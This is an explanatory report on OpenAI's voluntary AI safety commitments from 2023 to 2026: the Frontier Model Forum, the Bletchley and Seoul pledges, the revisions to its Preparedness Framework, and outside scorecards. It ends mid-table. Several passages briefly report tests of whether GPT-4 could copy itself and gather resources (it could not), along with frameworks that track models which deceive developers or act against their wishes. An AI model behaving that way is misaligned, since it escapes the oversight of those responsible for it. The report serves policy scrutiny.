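# OpenAI's voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2024: the Frontier Model Forum, Bletchley and Seoul

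## What OpenAI promised in 2023: the Frontier Model Forum and the Bletchley submission

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, made a series of public promises about AI safety in 2023 and 2024. In July 2023 it co-founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In October 2023 it gave the UK government a written account of its safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park, and in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit in Seoul. All of these commitments are voluntary, meaning that no law penalises the company for breaking them.

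The promises concern frontier models, which are roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each document defines the term differently, so the models covered also differ. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is narrower, because its promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any already released. It lists GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as already released, so those promises covered any stronger successor but not GPT-4 itself.

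### The White House commitments

Governments turned to voluntary promises in 2023 largely because laws are slow to pass. ChatGPT had been public for less than eight months when the White House announced its agreement with the companies in July. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) predicted that binding rules would take time, whether they came as executive orders, regulations or statutes, and that the promises would provide some accountability meanwhile. The White House described them as only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed them in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial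 Intelligence Companies* (2023) but said binding regulation had to follow.

Seven companies signed up at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, IBM and Nvidia among them, joined in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to:

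1. test models by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model do harmful things, with both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments, and set up or join a forum for developing common standards;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and from insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
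5. help users tell when sound or images come from an AI;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Much of the wording lets the company decide how much is enough. Under the sixth commitment, for instance, a company's reports need to cover tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as the company considers it responsible to disclose them. Still, the list became the template for what followed. Companies could meet the second commitment by founding an industry forum, and the UK government took six of its nine topics for Bletchley from what companies had promised in July.

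### The Frontier Model Forum as announced

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), gave it four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies, and to support uses of AI against society's biggest problems. The fourth aim has the same examples as the eighth White House commitment, including early cancer detection. The Forum has since dropped the fourth aim and kept the other three.

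Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to making them safe, and were willing to contribute to joint work. The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excluded every model already on the market. The Forum has since adopted a more workable membership test, under which a model counts if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months.

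The founders also said that an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds would guide strategy. They would then establish a charter, funding arrangements, a working group and an executive board, and would consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design. Their plans for the first year included a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks, and secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks.

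### What became of it

Most of the Forum's institutional structure is in place. In October 2023 the founders appointed Chris Meserole, who had run an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, as executive director. Members' fees fund the Forum, which is a registered non-profit, and a board of members' staff oversees it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, which is very little for a body whose members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

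Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments, according to the Forum's announcement at the time. Its entry conditions became more specific by then or soon after. The Forum's *Membership* page says a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. No other company has joined since. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026, lists the same six members.

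The Forum's founders had promised to set up an advisory board within months, and they repeated the promise in October 2023 in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Nearly the same sentence was still on the Forum's *Our purpose* page in May 2024. By September 2024 its *Our mission* page described a global board with leaders from academia and civil society, but still in the future tense. Two years later that sentence was gone from the page. The Forum's annual report lists six board members, one from each company (OpenAI's is Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy), and no advisory board. One could conceivably have met without publicity, but it is far more likely that the Forum never formed it and let lapse the part of the original design meant to bring in outside voices.

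In October 2023 the four companies and a group of philanthropists, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, committed over $10 million to a new AI Safety Fund for independent research. The announcement gives only the total, so OpenAI's share is unknown. A first round of grants paid $4 million to 12 recipients. A second, in November 2025, paid more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, whom the fund's reviewers chose from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Two rounds in two years is slow for this field, but the grants have produced usable work. One helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions with photographs and micrographs to measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

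The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, with an advisory committee that included independent experts. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Money for independent tests of the companies' models now passes through a body that those companies oversee.

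The Forum has been fairly productive on best practices. It started with a shared definition of red-teaming in October 2023 and has since published a series of short issue briefs and four longer technical reports, which cover capability assessment, risk categories and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessment. (A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a company must add safeguards or stop.) A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a company should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts, and those it should keep to itself.

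The founders had promised a public library of evaluations. The closest thing to it in the annual report is the work of grantees, which is only partly public. SecureBio makes the virology test it built available to safety teams, regulators and academics. A second set, of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, was awaiting a review of whether releasing it would be dangerous. The possible danger is a decent reason to hold such material back, but a weaker reason to withhold evaluations in general, which the library was supposed to cover.

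Information-sharing took longest. The founders were already working on a disclosure process in October 2023, but the six members did not all sign an agreement until March 2025, twenty months after the launch. It covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Only members take part, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, although the founding statement had also mentioned governments and other stakeholders.

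In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It planned a trial with AI companies outside the Forum and said it would add further channels to governments "as needed". There are no figures for how much members share or how often, and no breakdown by company, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI contributes, if anything.

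### The lobbying objection

Critics had doubts about the Forum from the day it launched. Confino (2023) suggested in a Fortune article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, that it might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, told him that any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count as lobbying. Fagan thought lawmakers would have to rely on the companies, since only the companies know how their models were built and regulators "will always be behind". But he held policymakers responsible for resisting undue influence. The timing added to the suspicion. OODA Loop, a news digest, pointed out that developers were uniting around voluntary guardrails just before American and European lawmakers were due to push for binding ones.

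A writer for the technology news site Futurism made a different complaint, calling the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft answered Fortune's questions by pointing to their press release. The Forum gave a fuller reply in its *Progress Update* of August 2024, writing that its goal is "to inform and educate, not to lobby", and it has a policy against lobbying. Meserole opened his 2026 testimony by declining to advocate specific measures. He then advised Congress to strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law. These requests are mild and arguably sensible, but they concern policy and come from a body that AI companies fund.

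The reply is convincing against the narrow charge, because there is no sign in the Forum's record of a campaign for or against a particular bill. It is much less convincing against the broader worry that the companies would write their own rules, because the Forum's main job is to write down what counts as good practice, and everyone on its board works for a company to which the practices apply. An advisory board of outsiders would have been the obvious way to address that worry.

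### What the UK asked for

The UK held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In September, its Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies, and the government published their answers on 27 October. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six companies, but its collection of the policies includes a seventh, Inflection.

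The request covered nine areas. Six came from the July commitments: evaluating and red-teaming models, reporting on them and sharing information, securing model weights, giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated material, and researching risks. The UK Government added misuse monitoring and controls on training data. The ninth area, and the most demanding, was "responsible capability scaling". The government said a company doing this would assess risks before building or releasing a model, set thresholds in advance, tie particular safeguards to each threshold, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The thresholds should be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Companies would also tell the authorities when a model crossed a threshold.

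The government presented the paper as a set of options and said it did not intend to mandate any particular combination of policies. It had asked for a description rather than promises, but OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) treats both Bletchley and Seoul as voluntary commitments the company had made.

### What OpenAI answered

*OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) largely reports work already done, including red-teaming of GPT-4 by outside experts before its release. Testers put the same questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They found that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build a weapon, but that it sometimes cut several hours off the research with no loss of accuracy. In hacking tests, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting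 them. It wrote effective scam messages when a tester supplied background on the target. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and the models failed.

OpenAI published the awkward findings along with the reassuring ones. But they are weak evidence that it keeps its promises, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before OpenAI had made any of these commitments. DALL-E 3, an image generator, is better evidence because it was OpenAI's first major release after the White House commitments, and OpenAI treated it as covered by them. Red-teamers checked whether it could draw useful instructions for making weapons and found minimal risk. OpenAI also published a system card, its term for a report on a model's tests, limits and risks, before adding DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. It did the same for GPT-4's ability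 to read images.

The answer also describes measures OpenAI already had in place. The most important was the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with Microsoft, its main investor and partner. The board had to approve either company's deployment of any model above a certain capability threshold, which OpenAI did not disclose. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. Training a model did not require the board's approval, although the UK paper had asked companies to assess risks at that stage too. OpenAI also listed a scheme paying between $200 and $20,000 for reports of security flaws, and a rule against sharing its model weights with anyone except Microsoft.

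OpenAI's submission did not address what the UK had asked in two areas. The UK wanted companies to find and remove training data that could give a model dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote about filtering out hate speech, adult content and spam, and about letting website owners block its crawler, which is mostly a copyright matter. The UK also wanted governments to see more of how companies develop and deploy models, but OpenAI offered only its system cards, which are public.

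One of OpenAI's promises was a confidential channel for disclosing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had started a working group inside the Frontier Model Forum to build it, beginning with weapons-related capabilities and others such as self-replication and deception. The channel was meant to serve "frontier labs and other AI labs". The Forum's agreement of March 2025, seventeen months later, is recognisably the same mechanism, but it does not include the other labs.

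OpenAI also said it planned to give 20% of the compute it had secured by June 2023 to a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI used the word "plan", which is weaker than "will", and set no schedule for handing over the compute. The 20% was also a share of a fixed stock, so it would shrink each year relative to OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more. Still, this is the only promise in the submission that attaches a number to what OpenAI would do in future, which makes it the easiest to check.

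OpenAI's largest promise concerned capability scaling, the area the UK cared about most. OpenAI had no policy to show yet, but it was developing a "Preparedness Framework", a set of published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. The framework would cover cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, and would include "a spectrum of actions to protect against catastrophic outcomes". The submission contains no thresholds for these risks and no commitment to pause.

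Reviewers who read OpenAI's submission in October 2023 quoted a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", a name OpenAI also used in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a post from the same week. Later copies of the submission use "Preparedness Framework" instead. They also include a note explaining that OpenAI avoided the rival term "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capabilities can jump through better algorithms without any increase in scale. OpenAI evidently edited the text after publishing it, and it is unclear whether it changed anything besides the name. OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, less than seven weeks after the summit closed.

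## The Seoul commitments and the framework OpenAI used to meet them

The UK had asked companies to describe their policies at Bletchley, and at the next summit, in Seoul, the hosts asked them to make commitments. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, a document like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by the following summit, which France held in February 2025. OpenAI had published its framework five months before Seoul, so the question for OpenAI is whether that framework, which it later rewrote, does what the commitments require.

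### What the companies promised

The commitments are set out in eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Outcome 1, managing risk, covers paragraphs I to V, in which companies agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds, explain their safeguards, decide in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. Outcome 2, accountability, covers only paragraph VI, in which companies agree to assign the roles and resources needed to meet the first five commitments. Outcome 3, transparency, covers paragraphs VII and VIII.

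Under paragraph II, each company sets the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It has to explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. A note at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but doesn't specify who should be able to do so. The UK's Bletchley paper was stricter, calling for thresholds on which different observers would reach the same answer. The sensible reading of the note is that outsiders should be able to check too, since a threshold that only the company can check is of little use to anyone else, but a company could dispute that reading.

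In Paragraph IV, the strongest promise, a company commits to continue developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risks would stay below its thresholds. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can achieve this. The paragraph makes no exception for competition. Its weakness is that the company sets the thresholds, judges the safeguards and decides whether the extreme case has arrived, so a company with generous thresholds could keep the promise for years without giving up anything.

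The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times elsewhere in the commitments. It qualifies the duty to assess risks before and during training, the use of results from internal and external evaluations, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with those governments.

Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The commercial exception is narrower than a blanket exception for trade secrets because a company has to weigh secrecy against the public interest, though the company itself makes that judgment. Paragraph VIII is weaker still. Companies must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess their models'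 risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether the companies follow those frameworks. A company that involved none of these groups could comply by saying so.

The companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices", from red-teaming to building AI for the world's greatest challenges. These are the eight White House commitments, in the same order and similar terms. The main difference is which models they cover. The White House promises about particular models did not cover a new model that only equalled the best one already on the market, but the Seoul definition of frontier AI includes it.

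### How much Seoul added for OpenAI

In a safety update on the day of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) described the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken" and listed ten practices it already used. Several relate directly to the Seoul commitments. OpenAI tested models before release, and more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, its newest model. It restricted access to training environments and its most valuable algorithmic secrets, and it had a procedure for making safety decisions with board oversight. Other practices, such as protecting children and elections, mostly concern harms that the Seoul thresholds do not cover.

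OpenAI admitted to gaps only at the end. It wrote that, as it moved towards its next frontier model, it would need security that could ultimately withstand sophisticated attacks by states and would add time for safety testing before major launches, but it did not say how much time.

OpenAI was mostly right that it had already taken these steps. Its framework had thresholds with written reasons, a limit on which models it would deploy and another on which it would keep developing. The framework also went beyond the Seoul commitments with its promise of audits by independent third parties. The Seoul commitments added a role for home governments in setting thresholds, a duty to explain changes publicly, and blunter wording about not developing a model at all. They also made the thresholds harder to abandon, because no earlier promise to a government had required OpenAI to have any.

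In its update before the Paris summit, OpenAI pointed to its framework from December 2023 rather than writing a new one for the deadline.

### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

In the first version, OpenAI tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model copying itself or doing AI research unaided. Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. For example, a model rated medium for persuasion would write about as persuasively as a typical newspaper op-ed, while one rated critical could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels from medium upwards were speculative.

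OpenAI scores a model twice in each category. It first tests the model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to find the worst it can do. It then repeats the tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI may deploy the model only if the second score is medium or below, and may develop it further only if that score is high or below, although work that makes the model safer can continue in any case. A high first score also obliges OpenAI to tighten security to protect the model from theft.

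Testing was to continue throughout training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. A Preparedness team would run the tests and report monthly. A Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leadership, would review the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive or a delegate would make the decision, with or without the group's participation, and the board could reverse it. Nobody outside OpenAI would have a vote. The main outside check was third-party audits, and the advisory group, the leadership or the board would decide when to hold them.

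### What changed in April 2025

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which was previously part of model autonomy. OpenAI moved the rest of autonomy, along with nuclear and radiological threats, to a list of "research categories" that it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds.

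OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse, and that many of the solutions had to come from society as a whole. The argument is reasonable for ordinary propaganda, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 description of critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

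OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in its work. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger, and one rated Critical creates an unprecedented danger.

The deployment rule changed more fundamentally. In 2023, safeguards had to bring a model's score back down to medium. Since 2025, a model rated High keeps that rating, and OpenAI may release it once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company presented this as a stronger requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review from AI Lab Watch, found the new framework clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and welcomed its attention to models acting against their developers' wishes inside the company. But the safeguards sections contain little about how certain OpenAI has to be that its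 measures work, so the reviewer thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The 2025 rule for Critical models is stricter as written. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, whereas the 2023 version allowed development to continue if safeguards brought the score back down to High.

Outside scrutiny weakened. The new version replaces the promise of independent third-party audits of the evaluations with third-party testing where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and where such testing is "available and feasible". The US government's role is to give feedback on which risks to track, which OpenAI takes into account "where appropriate". OpenAI did keep its Seoul promise to explain changes, by including a change log and reasons for the main revisions.

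### A model that reaches "high" in biology

If OpenAI trained a model that could guide someone with a basic biology education through making a known pathogen, it would rate the model high under both versions of its framework. The second version compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as other AI tools improve.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI tightens security and holds back the release. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters and perhaps limits access to trusted users. Then it repeats the biology tests with these protections in place, again trying to draw out the most dangerous answers the model can give. If the model now helps only experts, it scores medium and OpenAI may release it. If it can still help the beginner, OpenAI may keep developing it but may not deploy it.

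Under the 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group receives the test results in a Capabilities Report. If the group determines that the model is High, OpenAI has to bring its security up to a matching standard. Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, the measures against each, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. If the group is confident that the safeguards are enough, it recommends release, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A model released this way is as capable as it was when tested, but OpenAI has concluded that dangerous users are unlikely to get enough help from it to cause severe harm.

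The second procedure is more realistic in one respect, because monitoring accounts and banning dangerous users can prevent an attack but wouldn't change a model's score when OpenAI repeats the biology tests. But it also makes the release decision harder to check. A government tester with access to the protected model could have rerun the 2023 tests and disputed a score of medium. Under the 2025 rules that tester can still check whether the model is High, as Seoul's paragraph II requires, but release now depends on the word "sufficiently", which has no number or test attached to it.

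The two versions also classify some models differently. A model that helps an expert develop a new but fairly weak biological threat would have been high under the 2023 version, but under the 2025 definitions that ability alone makes it neither High nor Critical.

### If a rival releases a risky system

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its own safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

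OpenAI's reasoning rests on marginal risk, the danger its own model adds to existing risk. If a rival's model will already teach a beginner to make a pathogen, refusals by OpenAI's model prevent little, because the beginner can use the rival's. A less friendly reading is that the clause gives OpenAI room to compete. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news story about the update, linked the change to growing commercial pressure to deploy models quickly. Both readings can be true, since the marginal-risk argument is most useful to a company worried about falling behind.

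Whether the clause conflicts with Seoul's paragraph IV depends on what a threshold measures. If it measures the harm OpenAI's own model could do, a rival's recklessness is irrelevant, and loosening safeguards beyond the threshold breaks the commitment. If it measures the danger the model adds to what already exists, the rival's release makes OpenAI's contribution smaller, and looser safeguards may still keep the model within the limit. The Seoul signatories may define thresholds by estimates of risk, by deployment context or by "other relevant risk factors", which allows either measure. OpenAI could therefore probably use the clause without violating the wording of paragraph IV.

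But the clause fits badly with the purpose of the commitments. Getting sixteen companies to promise the same thing gives each less reason to fear that the others will undercut it. If all of them had OpenAI's clause, each would need to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, which might never have signed anything. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI alone decides whether that condition is met.

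Rivals can also affect the outcome in a less visible way. Whenever the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. None of the rival clause's conditions apply to that ordinary judgement.

### From promises to legal duties

California and the EU have since built safety frameworks into their rules, through California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI covers both with one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and in places went beyond what the law required; those parts are still voluntary.

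The legal document is broader elsewhere. It covers the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the Preparedness Framework's. It again includes manipulation as a risk category, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no levels for it. In biology, the second of three tiers repeats the 2025 definition of High almost word for word. The document has no rival clause. If a model's remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not deploy it without further safeguards, though the company still makes the initial judgement of what is acceptable. OpenAI also commits to reviewing the document at least once a year and publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

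Violating California's AI safety law could cost OpenAI millions of dollars, whereas breaking a Seoul commitment would damage only its reputation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law when it released a new coding model. OpenAI denies the accusation.

The Preparedness Framework is overdue for revision. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later it promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*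 (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later, when the 2025 version was apparently still in force.

That version required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether those controls met the Critical standard, which the 2025 framework had not defined. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and the framework did not require anyone outside the company to confirm that judgment.

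It is also unclear who now does the work that the 2023 framework assigned to the Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the safety documentation that developers should be required to have before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November 2026.

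## How outside reviewers scored OpenAI's published documents

OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards satisfy its framework, so outsiders have had to judge the company mostly by what it publishes. Several groups have scored its documents since 2023, each with its own system. OpenAI usually comes first or second among AI companies, but its scores range from 33% to 83%.

### The Bletchley submission

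In October 2023, within days of the UK publishing the companies' safety policies, 15 researchers led from Cambridge University scored six of them. The researchers, who included Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared each policy with the 42 practices in the government's paper, giving 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for possibly meeting it and 0 for not meeting it.

OpenAI scored 74%, a C on the reviewers' scale. Anthropic led with 82%, followed by Microsoft and Google DeepMind with 75% each, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. The maximum was 84 points, so OpenAI was about one point behind Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

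The reviewers thought OpenAI's safety research was excellent and its security slightly weaker than that of other companies. OpenAI lost most of its points on responsible capability scaling because it had not yet published its policy. Microsoft lost points in the same area because it had only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

The C was a fair grade for what OpenAI had published by October, but the main reason for it no longer applied once the company published its framework in December.

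The scoring was also fairly generous, since an answer that might or might not meet a practice earned half marks. Some practices were easy to meet. All six companies got full credit for conducting research to advance AI safety, a practice the reviewers suspected the government had worded too broadly. But no company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data, and none was properly prepared for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

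Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to indefinitely halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, read the same six policies with Matthew Gray. Both ranked OpenAI higher than the Cambridge-led group had. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares put OpenAI close behind Anthropic, Gray put the two roughly level, and both put Google DeepMind and Microsoft well behind those two.

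The assessments differ because the Cambridge-led group checked the policies against the government's list, while Soares and Gray asked how seriously each company took the most extreme risks. Gray called OpenAI's plan to work out how to control superhuman AI in four years "wildly unrealistic", but he gave the company credit for making a prediction that could be proved wrong. He also thought OpenAI could not be properly compared with Anthropic until it released its scaling policy.

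Soares gave little weight to a high rank and would have given all six companies an F. He believes that nobody can responsibly build more capable AI at present, so his F applies to the whole industry and is little help in assessing OpenAI in particular. He made a stronger objection when he argued that companies' behaviour matters more than their written answers to governments. He wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company is.

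Gray made a similar complaint about method, writing that a reviewer has little to evaluate unless a company disputes the questions or gives a plainly bad answer. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another offered up to $20,000, but that difference doesn't help a reviewer decide which company is safer.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed companies more systematically. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded from the original text, and scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

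OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic got 24 and Google 23, the average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI missed the points for:

- having a programme to detect insider threats;
- reporting its model's limitations;
- reporting the uses for which the model is appropriate;
- empowering its trust and safety teams;
- supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI.

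Most of these points were rare. No company got the one for helping citizens understand AI, only Google and Inflection got the one for trust and safety teams, and only Anthropic got the one for insider threats. OpenAI could have had an insider-threat programme without disclosing it, since the White House had not asked companies to publish their security arrangements.

The two missed points on reporting are more damaging because public reporting is the only commitment that a company cannot keep in private, and OpenAI already had system cards for this purpose. But Wang and colleagues judged each company's reporting only on its flagship model, so OpenAI may have published the missing information about other models.

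OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to get the point for red-teaming every kind of risk the White House had listed. They were also the only ones to get the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, direct access to theirs.

The ranking at the top is less reliable than the precise scores imply. OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 judgements before resolving the differences with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

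Some points were also easy to earn. The researchers gave credit for a step in the right direction even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to market them.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, got a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, in most cases because they were members of the Frontier Model Forum. But the Forum's information-sharing agreement came after the study's cut-off date, so the point probably reflected membership more than any regular exchange of information.

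The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that the Forum improves its members' practices, because Amazon and Meta had belonged for only seven months by the cut-off, and the members are large developers with more to publish about their models than companies such as Salesforce or Palantir.

The 83% score is also relevant to the Seoul commitments, because the Seoul signatories affirmed the same eight practices. But the White House list includes neither thresholds nor a promise to stop developing a model that a company cannot make safe. These are the most important part of the Seoul commitments, and none of the 30 indicators measures them.

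### The safety frameworks

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the Seoul signatories shortly after their deadline in February 2025. It found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six companies got an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, so OpenAI got a B- at most. The group did not state in its announcement OpenAI's exact grade or whether OpenAI was one of the ten.

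The group criticised every company's thresholds, including OpenAI's, as vague and incomplete. It also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. These comments apply to OpenAI's first framework, which the company replaced two months later.

SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, examined the second version in far more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Companies scored lower for writing "we may" than for writing "we will".

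OpenAI came second with 33%, one percentage point behind Anthropic. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
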